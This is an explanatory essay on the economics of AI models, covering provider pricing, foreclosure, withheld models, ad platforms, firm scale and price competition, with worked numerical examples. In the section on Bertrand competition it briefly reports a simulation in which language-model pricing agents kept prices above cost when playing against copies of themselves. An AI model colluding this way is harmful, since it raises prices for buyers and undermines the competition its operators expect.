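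No single access fee suits both heavy and light users, so providers offer several plans and let customers choose. *Pricing Access to Dynamic Information Services* (2025) finds this pattern across the industry. Plans for individuals offer a limited amount of use per period at a flat fee, and the bigger plans cost less per unit. Developers can pay a premium for guaranteed speed, or roughly half the ordinary price if they wait for spare capacity. A lawyer with a hearing in the morning takes the fast service and a writer with a week to deliver takes the slow one, so the provider can charge the lawyer more without knowing what the work is worth to either of them.

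Providers can also charge by customer or by result. A fee of 5 per cent of the price of the finished job would bring in $2.50 on a $50 page and $250 on a $5,000 grant application. Polsia charges this way, taking 20 per cent of its customers' revenue. The provider has to be able to see the sales, which is easy for a company that runs its customers' shops and hard for one that only sells them text.

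Providers can also learn what customers will pay by changing prices and watching how they respond. *Cold-Start Pricing of LLM Services under Two-Sided Learning* (2026) models a provider that does this while its users are still finding out what the service is worth to them. If serving customers is always profitable, the total profit the provider loses, compared with one that knew everything from the start, grows only with the cube root of the number of periods. Going from 1,000 periods to a million therefore multiplies the total loss by 10, while the average loss per period falls by a factor of 100. Users may get low prices while a provider is still learning, but it is likely to find out what they will pay.

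The last two ways go further, because the provider stops being only a supplier. It can sell its own product in its customers' market, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, which competes with programming tools such as Cursor that also run on Anthropic's models. It can also do the whole job, for example by offering shops a service that reads their catalogue and writes the pages with nobody checking them. The shop's next best option is a writer using the open model, at $12.52 a page, so the provider can charge up to that much, compared with $2.52 when it sold only the model. On the trade's 4,000 pages a week, that is up to $50,080 instead of $10,080, and the writer has no work left. However, the provider has to make pages that need no checking and deal with complaints when they are wrong.

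### One provider with two fees

Several economists have modeled what a powerful provider would do. In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, a National Bureau of Economic Research chapter, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) consider a country that buys AI from a single foreign company. The company charges each firm a fixed access fee and a usage fee for every unit the firm produces. Firms sell slightly different products, add a constant markup to their costs, and enter the market until none makes a profit. A firm that adopts AI stops using one type of worker, and those workers have to find jobs in the rest of the economy, where their arrival lowers wages.

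The two fees together can't exceed a limit that the authors call the adoption frontier, beyond which a firm would do better to drop AI. The highest possible usage fee is

(unit cost without AI) × (F / (F + A))^(1/(σ − 1)) − (labour cost per unit with AI)

where F is each firm's other fixed cost, A is the access fee and σ measures how readily customers switch between firms. Take the writer's trade, with $50 a page by hand and $10 of labour with AI. Let F be $1,000 and σ be 2, and hold wages and total spending fixed.

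| Access fee per firm | Highest usage fee per page | Number of firms, compared with no access fee |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $40 | 100% |
| $250 | $30 | 80% |
| $1,000 | $15 | 50% |
| $4,000 | $0 | 20% |

With no access fee, the formula gives the same $40 as before. An access fee lowers the usage fee the provider can charge, because a firm that works by hand doesn't have to pay for access. In the third row, a firm without AI has unit costs of $50 against its rivals' $25 and earns $1,000 before fixed costs, half what they earn. That just covers its own fixed cost, so it gains nothing by dropping AI or keeping it.

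Athey and Scott Morton find that a monopolist usually sets its fees on this frontier. A government that caps only one fee achieves little. If it limits the usage fee to $15, the company can add a $1,000 access fee, and half the firms disappear. The access fee is hardest on one-person businesses and other small firms, which have fewer sales to spread it over. Customers also lose variety, and the fees leave the country.

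Widespread adoption also limits what the provider can charge. When displaced workers accept lower pay, working without AI becomes cheaper. If the writer's next best job pays $40 an hour, the time to write a page costs $40 by hand and $8 for the 12 minutes it takes with AI, so the highest fee per page drops from $40 to $32.

The result depends on a single seller. Athey and Scott Morton say that open models, new competitors and fast followers might hold prices down, but leave that question to future research. They also assume that the provider's profits are spent abroad, which fits Portugal fairly well but the United States poorly. Because free entry drives every firm's profit to zero, their chapter focuses on customers, workers and countries, and barely addresses whether a particular small firm could do well.

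### Two firms that buy from the same provider

*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) looks at firms that fine-tune a rented model, which means improving it with their own data. The legal AI company Harvey and the publisher Thomson Reuters both fine-tuned OpenAI's models to build assistants for lawyers. Thomson Reuters reportedly spent 4,000 hours preparing 30,000 legal questions for its assistant.

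In the formal version, one provider sets a price for fine-tuning and a price for inference. Two competing firms then decide how much data to use, which determines the quality of their products, and after that they set their own prices. Sales of firm 1 are

1 − p₁ − θp(p₁ − p₂) + q₁ + θq(q₁ − q₂)

where p is price and q is quality. The two θs measure how easily customers move to the rival for a lower price or a better product. Fine-tuning costs the provider computing and costs the firm preparation, and both costs rise with the square of the amount of data.

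When customers care more about which product is better, the provider always gains and both firms always lose. Each firm buys more fine-tuning to keep up with the other, and the provider raises its price. If θp and both cost coefficients are 1 and the untuned model's quality is 0, raising θq from 0.5 to 1.5 increases the provider's profit by about 11 per cent and reduces each firm's profit by 25 per cent. The provider's share of the three companies' combined profit rises from 77 to 83 per cent.

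Fiercer price competition can raise the firms' profits, because firms with thin margins buy less fine-tuning and the provider may cut its fees to keep them buying. Cheaper computing always benefits the provider, but it can hurt the firms. If computing is expensive to begin with, a fall in its cost leads to so much extra spending on quality that both firms earn lower profits.

Qian and colleagues assume that neither firm can switch providers and that no third firm can enter. They also assume that the provider never sells directly to the public, though OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users of its own.

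### When the supplier is also a competitor

A supplier that competes with its customers can damage them without raising its prices. It can give them slower responses, tighter usage limits or fewer features than its own product gets. Economists call this foreclosure, which means using control over an input to weaken the firms that depend on it.

A provider doesn't always profit from slowing down a rival's service. Suppose it rents its model to a rival writing app with 100 customers for $4 a month per customer, and its own app earns $15 a month per customer. The provider slows down the rival's service and 20 of the rival's customers leave, so the provider loses $80 a month in fees. If ten of them move to the provider's app, it gains $150 a month. If only four do, it gains $60 and would have done better to leave the rival alone. If the rival switches to another company's model, the provider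 loses the whole $400 a month in fees.

*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) works out, in general, when a single provider will give its own app better service than it gives equally strong rivals that buy access to its model. The provider does this when the profit from customers it wins over exceeds the fees it loses as rivals leave. The gap in service widens when model quality matters more to users and when the provider earns more on its own app. It narrows when access fees are higher and when rivals are quicker to leave.

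A provider may treat all developers equally while they are deciding what to build on, then let the service get worse once they have committed. In Besanson's version, the provider stops just short of the point where a rival developer would pay to switch models. A developer who could earn $50,000 a year on another model but would have to spend $10,000 to switch will accept anything that leaves at least $40,000. Developers who expect this may never build on the model, which would hurt the provider too.

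Besanson then applies the theory to actual companies and finds that Google and OpenAI have the strongest incentives to favour their own products. Anthropic has little incentive to do so in its consumer business, because most of its revenue comes from selling to other companies, but it has more in programming tools, where Claude Code competes with Anthropic's customers. The paper calls its figures for individual companies illustrative, but they are less reliable than that implies. For Google it reports a service gap of 0.27, on a scale where the best possible service is 1, yet under the paper's own formula and values the gap cannot be larger than about 0.08. The formula multiplies the importance of the model (0.80) by Google's margin (0.40) and then by a term for market share that can hardly exceed a quarter. The reasoning about incentives still holds despite this problem with the figures.

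There is little sign that model providers have favoured their own products. In April 2026 Besanson found no public evidence that Anthropic was favouring Claude Code. Developers had complained that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was getting worse, and some suspected that Anthropic had moved computing power to newer models. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately, and a shortage of capacity would look much the same from outside. Microsoft controls the software on most office computers and has close ties to OpenAI, but it put Anthropic's models into its own assistant, Copilot.

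The theory has only one provider, but Besanson counts three major ones selling to businesses. Software that lets a firm choose a model for each request also makes it easier to switch providers. A provider that competes with its customers can bring some benefits, too. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) compares a single company that develops and adapts a model with two firms that divide those tasks. The single company pays no licence fee, so it has more reason to adapt the model well, but it gives up the chance to switch to a newcomer's model that would be cheaper to adapt.

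### Keeping the best model back

All these methods depend on customers being able to buy the model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it to only about a dozen partners through Project Glasswing, a programme meant to help them find and fix weaknesses in their software. The company had more than 300,000 business customers at the time. Besanson puts the gap between Mythos and the best model on general sale at 25 to 40 per cent on cybersecurity tests.

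Withholding a model gives the provider a different kind of power than slowing its service does. A rival app can make up for slow service with better design, but a security consultant working alone can't make up for lacking a model that her larger competitors have and she can't rent at any price. Besanson argues that the advantage lasts as long as the provider withholds the model. That goes a little too far, since another company may build one just as good.

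In this case a commercial motive is hard to find. Anthropic gave safety as its reason and promised a wider release once it had safeguards. Its partners included Google and Microsoft, which a company trying to hold back its competitors would be unlikely to choose. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The strictest exclusion had lasted about two months. Besanson accepts that holding back a dangerous model can be good for everyone, and proposes a test for distinguishing this from holding one back for commercial advantage: the provider should publish its reasons, admit every organisation with a comparable need, including competitors, and say what would have to happen before a general release.

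The restrictions may become more lasting. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on 24 November that both companies have models far more powerful than any they sell. She spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Many employees doubt the companies can release these models safely, and some people inside and outside the companies want to reserve future models for internal use. The public has seen a little of what the unreleased models can do, since an Anthropic mathematician used one, a version of Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

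One idea is that AI companies would keep their strongest models in-house and give outsiders access through products for business, science and mathematics. For a small firm, this would be a worse version of the whole-job case. There, the writer could at least pay to use the provider's model and compete with the provider's finished pages. Here, the provider would sell results, and nobody else could rent the model that produced them. The provider would also control which kinds of work it sold and to whom.

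Mills describes a debate, and neither company has announced such a policy. OpenAI said it had new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". Holding back a model would cost either company money, because it would earn no fees from that model, and both spend enormous sums on training. That gives them a reason to sell as much as they safely can, perhaps including the kind of finished work their customers sell.

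### How large a lead, and for how long

The usual reply is that rivals keep the lead small, and some analysts even expect selling models to become a business with very thin margins. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average. On its index of ability, the gap was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag was longer in some areas, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, at six to seven months in cybersecurity in October and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

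SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, thinks the average gap between labs is misleading because the gap widens and narrows. In its account, a leading lab makes a discovery and pulls ahead, then the others work out what it did, copy it and catch up. A provider would have the most power over prices just after it pulls ahead.

A provider may be able to charge a lot for four months, but it has to recover what the model cost to train. Banerjee and Wang's condition is that the margin on each unit of use, multiplied by all the use the model will ever get, must at least equal the training cost. Suppose a model cost $1 billion to train, writers use it for 100 million pages a month, and each page costs ten cents to serve. With the three-minute lead, the provider charges $2.52 a page and makes $242 million a month, so it recovers the training cost in a little over four months. If the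 lead saves only one minute, the provider can charge at most about $0.85, makes about $75 million a month, and needs 13 months. If a rival catches up after four months, the provider roughly breaks even with the three-minute lead and loses about $700 million with the one-minute lead.

AI companies have had trouble earning back what they spend on new models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's gross profit during GPT-5's four months as its main model did not cover what the company had spent on research and development in the four months before the launch. OpenAI may still have been right to build it, since each model helps win customers for the next. A lab that stays four months ahead can keep charging for that lead, but it has to keep paying for new models, and much of what it collects goes to the companies that supply its computing.

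The value of a provider's lead also depends on the work. A shop that wants a clear description of a kettle gains nothing from a model that is better at mathematics. Once an open-weight model can write the page in 12 minutes, the provider no longer has a lead in this trade, however far ahead it may be in others. In programming, a better model can still be worth the extra money. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) quotes one developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted coding costs about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek. For a programmer whose time is worth $50 an hour, the extra $9.50 is worth paying if the better model saves more than 11 minutes of each hour. It is more likely to save that much on a difficult program, where a wrong turn can waste an afternoon, than on a small bug.

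Customers seem to pay for quality. *State of AI* (2026) examined 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter, a service that sells many companies' models through one account, and found almost no relation between a model's price and how much people used it. Customers used closed models for more valuable work at high prices, and open ones for large volumes of cheaper tasks. The data include models as old as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so they describe a market with weaker open-weight models than those of late 2026. Customers may also have been paying for reliability or out of habit as much as for ability.

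Finally, the provider has to be ahead of every rival. Being four months ahead of Kimi is worth little to Anthropic on any task that OpenAI's or Google's newest model does equally well, because a customer can buy that model at the rival's price instead. A provider would need a clear lead over all its rivals in a kind of work that many people pay for, and would have to keep it for most of a year if the advantage is modest. That could happen after a sudden advance in AI research. It could also happen if all the leading labs kept their best models internal at the same time and sold finished work made with them, while the public chose among older models. That arrangement would end if one lab released its best model or if an open-weight model caught up.

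## The case that firms with customers and distribution take the gain

A writer who can rent an excellent model for ten cents still has to find shops that want her pages. Distribution is the means of reaching customers, including search results, app stores, marketplaces and a company's existing customer accounts. When anyone can produce a decent page in 12 minutes, a shop owner may get 50 offers and have time to look at three. Whoever decides which three the owner sees can charge writers for a place among them.

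If shops could compare every writer, the price of a page would fall to $10.10 and shops would get the saving. But if a website chooses which writers they see, the writers compete to be shown, and the website can collect the saving instead.

### An auction for one advertisement

Five writers can each make a page for $10.10, and shops still pay $50 a page. Each new shop orders ten pages, which brings in $500 and costs $101, leaving a margin of $399. A search site has room for one advertisement, and one in 20 shop owners who click on it places an order. A click is therefore worth $399 ÷ 20, or $19.95, to any of the five writers.

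The site runs a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the runner-up's bid. Each writer does best by bidding what a click is worth to her. Bidding less wouldn't reduce what she pays if she wins but could lose her a click worth having, and bidding more could win her a click that costs more than it brings in. So all five bid $19.95, and the 20 clicks it takes to get one order cost the winner $399. She still earns $50 an hour, as she did before AI, and the site gets the entire saving. When a page took an hour to write, it cost $50, so no writer could afford to pay for clicks.

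The winner gains only if a click is worth more to her than to the runner-up. Suppose some writers turn more visitors into customers than others, so a click is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $20 to a given writer. On average, with n writers bidding, the winner's click is worth 20n/(n + 1) dollars and she pays 20(n − 1)/(n + 1).

| Writers bidding | Value of a click to the winner | Price she pays | What she keeps |
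|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $13.33 | $6.67 | $6.67 |
| 4 | $16.00 | $12.00 | $4.00 |
| 9 | $18.00 | $16.00 | $2.00 |
| 19 | $19.00 | $18.00 | $1.00 |
| 99 | $19.80 | $19.60 | $0.20 |

AI weakens sellers' position by adding bidders. The winner out of 99 writers is better at selling than the winner out of two, but she keeps far less because another bidder is nearly as good.

The site's income depends on shops not comparing many writers. If they compare enough to push the price of a page down to $30, the margin on an order falls to $199 and a click is worth $9.95, and at $10.10 a page a click is worth nothing.

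A marketplace can take its share as a commission instead. On a $50 page it could charge almost 80 per cent before writers were better off doing other work. Real commissions are far lower. Max Sinclair of Azoma.ai, quoted in ChannelX's *OpenAI’s 4% ChatGPT checkout fee signals a shift in agentic commerce* (2026), puts Amazon's referral fees at 8 to 15 per cent. Even the top rate would take $7.50 of the writer's $39.90 gain. Sellers of physical goods have smaller margins. Someone who makes $8 on a $40 item would lose $6 of that profit to a 15 per cent fee.

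### Crowded app stores

The number of new apps has grown faster than downloads, so many of them get no audience, according to TweakTown (2026). New releases on Apple's App Store fell by 48 per cent between 2016 and 2024, then rose by 30 per cent in 2025 to nearly 600,000, according to Sensor Tower figures in *The Vibe Coding Effect?* (Tilley, 2026). (Vibe coding means making software by describing it to an AI tool.) In the first quarter of 2026, releases were 84 per cent higher than a year earlier. TechSpot (2026) expected more than a million new apps over the year, against a record of 890,000 in 2016, and attributed the surge mainly to people with little or no coding experience.

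Most of the million apps may be no threat to a good one. But a reviewer whose site receives many apps wrote in MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* that the mix hasn't become much worse, partly because experienced developers are also releasing more. That is worse for someone like Troy Johnston, with his credit-card app, than a flood of bad apps would be, because the developer of a good app can earn enough to outbid him for advertisements.

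### Advertising inside ChatGPT

OpenAI began selling advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, so it now sells access to customers as well as models. A freelance writer can pay OpenAI both for the model that drafts her pages and for ads to reach a shop that might buy them. OpenAI's system uses a language model to infer what the user wants from the conversation and then runs an ad auction, as Osmundson (2026) explains in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*.

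ChatGPT ads had a minimum spend of $200,000 at launch, according to the marketing agency guide *How Much Do ChatGPT Ads Cost in 2026?* (2026), but since May any business has been able to start with a small daily budget. Advertisers bid in a second-price auction. The agency puts the cost of a click at $3 to $5 for most online shops and $8 to $25 in finance, law and software. If one click in 20 leads to a sale, a founder selling a $10-a-month program pays at least $160 for each customer, even at $8 a click. Earning that back takes at least 16 months, and longer after running costs.

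The number of advertisers bidding for ChatGPT ads is growing fast. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports 20,000 advertisers in late August and more than 100,000 in October. The comparison may overstate the growth, because the October figure, from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, counts everyone who has ever run a campaign.

ChatGPT's advertising revenue reached an annual rate of $1 billion in August, $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026). OpenAI's goals were $2.5 billion in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030 (Axios, *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform*, 2026), but at the rates reported so far, this year's total can't be much above $1.3 billion. The growth came partly from new countries and new advertisers, so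 it doesn't prove that each seller is paying more. Some agencies complained in August that the ads weren't working (MediaPost, *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B*, 2026). If they are right, sellers are not earning extra profit from the ads that OpenAI could capture through its auction.

OpenAI's attempt to take a commission on sales went badly. Its Instant Checkout feature let people buy products without leaving a chat. From late January 2026, OpenAI took 4 per cent of each sale by merchants on Shopify, which provides the software behind many small online shops (Lagonsin, *OpenAI to charge 4% fee on Shopify ChatGPT checkout*, 2026). Card processing brought the total to about 7 per cent (Shopifreaks, *Shopify confirms a 4% fee on sales made through ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI removed the feature on 4 March. The Keyword reports that OpenAI had found people compared products in ChatGPT but rarely paid there.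 Buyers could pay on the shop's own site just as easily, so OpenAI had little to charge for.

### What size adds to the same model

Large firms can often outbid small ones for advertising. Say a budgeting app made by one person earns $60 from each customer. If one in 20 clicks on her ad brings a customer, she can bid up to $3 a click. A bank with a similar app earns $200 per customer, because some users also open savings accounts, so it can bid up to $10. The bank wins the auction, pays $3 a click and keeps $140 per customer. Its AI is no better than hers, but it has more to sell. If a second bank values a customer at $190, the first has to pay $9.50 a click and keeps only $10 per customer, so most of the gain goes to the advertising platform.

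The bank can also offer the app to its existing customers without advertising, just as Microsoft and Google can add AI to office software that companies already use. If the app gives someone bad advice, the bank can afford to compensate them, which makes the app easier to trust.

Size also helps a firm run many AI agents at once. A hypothetical system that checks AI-written pages automatically might cost $500,000 to build and cut the writer's time per page from 12 minutes to two, saving $8.33 a page. It would pay for itself after 60,000 pages, which would take about six years for a writer who sells 200 pages a week and about three weeks for a company that sells a million pages a year.

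Large firms have more data for building such systems and are more likely to use it. In 2025, 69 per cent of large firms in the European Union used software that analyses business data to support decisions, compared with 11 per cent of small ones, according to The Brussels Times' *Large firms dominate EU e-business adoption, leaving small ones far behind*.

At its extreme, the scale argument predicts an economy of superstar firms. Competition makes very capable AI almost free, so everybody has it. But in each industry, one to three companies learn to run it at enormous scale and take most of the business in their region with only a few hundred employees each. Because agents do the work, these companies don't need the hiring and layers of management that used to slow down large firms. Individuals can still compete, but only as anyone can open an online shop today while most shoppers go to Amazon.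 The gains go mostly to the companies' owners and a small skilled staff.

The scenario requires one company to run a million agents better than a thousand companies can run a thousand each. That is plausible if agents improve with customer data, since the leader's agents would then improve fastest, but much less plausible if they improve through better models that everyone can rent.

### Will AI make big firms bigger?

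Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) use a model of the whole economy to try to answer this question in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. They assume that firms differ in productivity and that the more productive ones are larger. In the model, customers of large firms are less sensitive to price, so these firms charge a higher markup, the amount by which the price exceeds the cost of making one more unit. With the paper's parameter values, a firm of typical size has a markup of 16 per cent, and one four times as large has a markup of 24 per cent.

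Any firm in the model can use AI, but it first has to pay a fixed cost for things like reorganising its work and training its staff. Only firms above a certain size find this worthwhile. When AI gets cheaper, two things happen:

- Firms that already use AI, which are mostly large, use more of it, cut their costs and win sales from everyone else.
- Some smaller firms start using AI and win sales back.

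The first effect is stronger while few firms use AI, and the second becomes stronger as AI spreads. The top tenth of firms therefore gain market share until about 15 per cent of all firms use AI, and lose it after that. The same happens when the fixed cost falls and AI's price does not change. In the page-writing trade, if the checking system cost $50,000 instead of $500,000, the solo writer would recover the money in about seven months. The pattern also holds when firms can improve AI with their own data.

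Firms can lose market share without losing profit. When cheaper AI causes the loss of share, the average markup keeps rising because firms that use AI don't pass on all of their savings. When a lower fixed cost causes it, the average markup rises at first and then falls.

The economists also studied data on American industries, measuring AI adoption by job advertisements that mention AI skills. Between 2010 and 2018, industries where such advertisements grew faster also became more concentrated. Growth one standard deviation higher was associated with a rise of about eight percentage points in the top firm's share of sales. Between 2019 and 2025, the link between adoption and concentration was close to zero. Markups rose with AI adoption in both periods. These are correlations, and the sales figures cover companies listed on the stock market, so they are weak evidence about solo businesses.

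The model also leaves out much of what worries small sellers. The number of goods-producing firms is fixed, so no new companies form, and existing firms only decide whether to use AI. They all reach buyers for free, with no platform in between. The forecast that large firms will lose ground therefore addresses the argument about scale but has almost no bearing on distribution.

### AI adoption by firm size

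The United States has probably passed the 15 per cent mark. The share of American businesses using AI rose from 17.3 per cent in November 2025 to 24.6 per cent by early October 2026, according to Census Bureau survey data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) breaks down the same survey by business size, averaging the six rounds up to 4 October.

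| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 250 or more | 40.7% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 1–4 | 23.3% |

Large firms use AI much more than small ones, but firms with one to four employees use it slightly more than those with five to 19. The survey leaves out businesses with no employees. It also counts a company as a user if any part of it uses AI, which is more likely in a company with 30 departments than in one with three people. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which used a special edition of the survey, found that 57 per cent of firms that use AI do so in three or fewer areas of the business.

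Until recently, the gap in AI use between larger and smaller firms was widening. Between December 2025 and May 2026, use grew among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In the European Union, 41 per cent of large firms and 11 per cent of small ones used AI in 2024, according to official figures cited in Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026* (2026).

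Firms can use AI without profiting from it, however. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69 per cent of firms used AI, with higher rates among younger and more productive firms. Nine in ten executives said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Their answers did not yet show a decisive advantage for large firms.

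### Ways around the platforms

A seller doesn't have to buy every order through an advertisement. If a shop comes back to the writer directly for ten more pages, she keeps the full $399. But other writers expect repeat orders too. If every new shop normally orders twice, a click is worth $39.90 to all of them, and the site collects the margin on the second order in advance. The writer profits only if her customers reorder more often than her rivals' customers do. If hers order three times, she still pays $39.90 a click and makes $399 per customer.

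She can also find customers without the site, through contacts and a reputation like Claire Vo's. That kind of audience takes time to build, and rivals can't rent it. It may not be enough for a company that wants millions of users, but a consultant who needs 30 clients may never need to advertise.

Buyers' own AI agents could weaken the platforms much more. In November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents pay for things with the user's approval, at first only for American subscribers to the expensive Pro plan (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). A shop owner's agent could read all 50 writers' offers, with no reason to favour the one that paid for an advertisement. The site would then have little to auction, and most of the saving would go to the shop. The writers who gain would be those with better than average pages who can't afford to advertise.

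Selling to AI agents is still awkward. Orders from AI shopping on Shopify have grown 15-fold, but tests by the company QAwerk found that shops' checkouts, product data and refunds weren't ready for agents (Jarboe, 2026, *Getting Your Product Into ChatGPT Isn't The Hard Part*). Platforms can also block agents, as Amazon does (Owen, 2026, *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue*).

The company that runs the agent could become the next gatekeeper. OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet purchases for now, but it already sells advertisements below ChatGPT's answers, though it keeps them separate from the answers themselves. Amazon agreed in February to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* (2026) argues that the two could dominate shopping through AI. A shop owner could avoid relying on OpenAI by running her agent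 on an open-weight model, but she would still need the marketplaces to give it access.

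## The case that selling models becomes a low-margin business

OpenAI can charge a shop owner less if she can move her agent to an open-weight model. In the writer's case, an equally good rival at ten cents a request cut the most a provider could charge from $40 to ten cents. Some economists and computer scientists expect most of the market for models to end up like this. AI companies would then sell huge amounts of a very valuable product but make little profit from it.

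### Why two sellers can be enough

The reasoning goes back to Joseph Bertrand, a nineteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose two providers sell identical models, and each pays 10 cents to serve a request. If both charge 50 cents, they share the customers. If one cuts its price to 49 cents, it gets all of them and earns 39 cents a request on twice as many requests. The other then goes to 48 cents. Undercutting is profitable at any price above 10 cents, so the price falls to 10 cents, and neither company earns anything towards the cost of training its model.

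A provider with lower costs than its rivals does a little better. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) describes a platform that sends requests to the cheapest provider whose answers are good enough. That provider's average profit per request settles at the difference between its cost and the next-lowest cost. If its cost is eight cents and its closest rival's is ten, it earns two cents.

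The argument works best when the products are nearly identical, the sellers have similar costs, and customers can see the prices and switch easily. But visible prices can also help the sellers. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) had AI agents set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. Agents that could see their rivals' past prices sometimes kept prices above cost when they played against copies of themselves. In Bertrand's model, sellers set their prices only once, so they face no retaliation.

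### How well models fit the conditions

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Akash Kapur, a visiting fellow there, think models fit the conditions unusually well. They write in *Up the Stack* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make models that perform much alike, and that hundreds of public tests let buyers see this. New methods spread quickly, so the companies spend similar amounts to reach the same quality. A railway could be the only one in its valley, but a model provider can serve customers almost anywhere. Customers can often switch providers just by changing a setting.

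Prices in the summer of 2026 behaved much as Bertrand would predict. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, lists the changes at the two companies. The last column of the table applies those prices to a made-up programming job with 100,000 tokens of new input, 20,000 of output and five million of cached text. Cached text is text the model has already read at an earlier step. It costs much less to process again, and it makes up the great majority of the tokens in this kind of work.

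| Change of model, 2026 | Input and output price per million tokens | Cached text per million tokens | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June) to GPT-6.1 Sol (September) | $5 and $30 to $2 and $10 | $0.50 to $0.10 | $3.60 to $0.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (June) to GPT-6 Luna (September) | $1 and $6 to $0.10 and $0.50 | $0.10 to $0.01 | $0.72 to $0.07 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) to Opus 5.5 (September) | $5 and $25 to $4 and $20 | $0.50 to $0.20 | $3.50 to $1.80 |
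| Claude Fable 5 (June) to Fable 5.1 (September) | $10 and $50, unchanged | $1 to $0.25 | $7.00 to $3.25 |

OpenAI made the first big cut to Luna's price weeks after launching it, and Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) points to pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. On 22 September, OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models within hours of each other. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the payments company Ramp, called it a price war that was reducing the companies' ability to profit from AI.

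Competition had been slower to lower the prices of the best models. Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest models and every 1.55 years for mid-range models, while flagship prices followed no steady downward trend. In July, OpenAI left the price of Sol, then the top version of GPT‑5.6, unchanged (*Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026), but three weeks later it cut that price too.

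A falling price doesn't prove the seller's margin is thin, because costs may be falling faster. If a request sells for $1 and costs 62 cents to serve, the margin is 38 per cent. If the price halves and the cost falls to 15 cents, the margin is 70 per cent. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 needs less computing than Opus 5 and that its price reflected this. Sellers in Bertrand's model of price competition would also pass on their savings, but they have no margin to begin with.

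### Labs between their customers and their suppliers

In May 2026, the economist Luis Garicano and his co-author Jesús Saa-Requejo reached a similar view of model prices in *Three theses on AI value capture* and asked who gets the money instead. They describe the labs as squeezed between customers who can leave immediately and suppliers with little competition. They argue that competition between labs will stay fierce, chip suppliers will keep their power, and much of the value will go to organisations that can rebuild their work around AI.

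Most successful software companies had a way to keep customers. People stay on Facebook because their friends are there. A customer of a language model, however, sends text and gets text back, and it makes no difference who else uses the model. If the leading labs all raised their prices, many customers would move to open-weight models.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo accept that labs can make a profit but expect them to spend it on the next model. They cite Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of training a leading model has risen about 2.4 times a year since 2016. At that rate, a lab that spends $1 billion this year will need to spend $2.4 billion next year and $5.8 billion the year after. If it keeps its profits instead of investing them, its competitors will catch up.

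Their example is EMI, the inventor of the CAT scanner. Its chief engineer won a Nobel Prize in 1979, but by 1980 the company had needed a rescue because it had put all its revenue from the scanner into staying ahead. Teece instead stresses the training and servicing that EMI couldn't offer and General Electric could. The difference matters for AI companies because they can't easily escape a research race, but they can build a sales and support business.

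Garicano and Saa-Requejo see one way a lab could build a lasting lead. Google beat Microsoft in search partly because more searches gave it better results, which brought in more searches. Customers' use of a model could improve it in the same way, perhaps in programming. But business customers usually keep their data on their own servers and forbid the labs from training on it, and the gap in scale between the labs and their followers is smaller than the gap between Google and Microsoft was.

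### Who gains from scarce chips

The labs' position is weaker still when they buy computing. Nvidia designs most AI chips, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. The tightest limit on supply in 2026 was TSMC's capacity for N3, one of its most advanced processes. AI chips took 9 per cent of N3 output in 2025, and forecasts cited by Garicano and Saa-Requejo put their share at 60 per cent in 2026 and 90 per cent in 2027. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* calls TSMC the "kingmaker" among the companies competing for that capacity. Makers of AI chips get priority over makers of phones and laptops.

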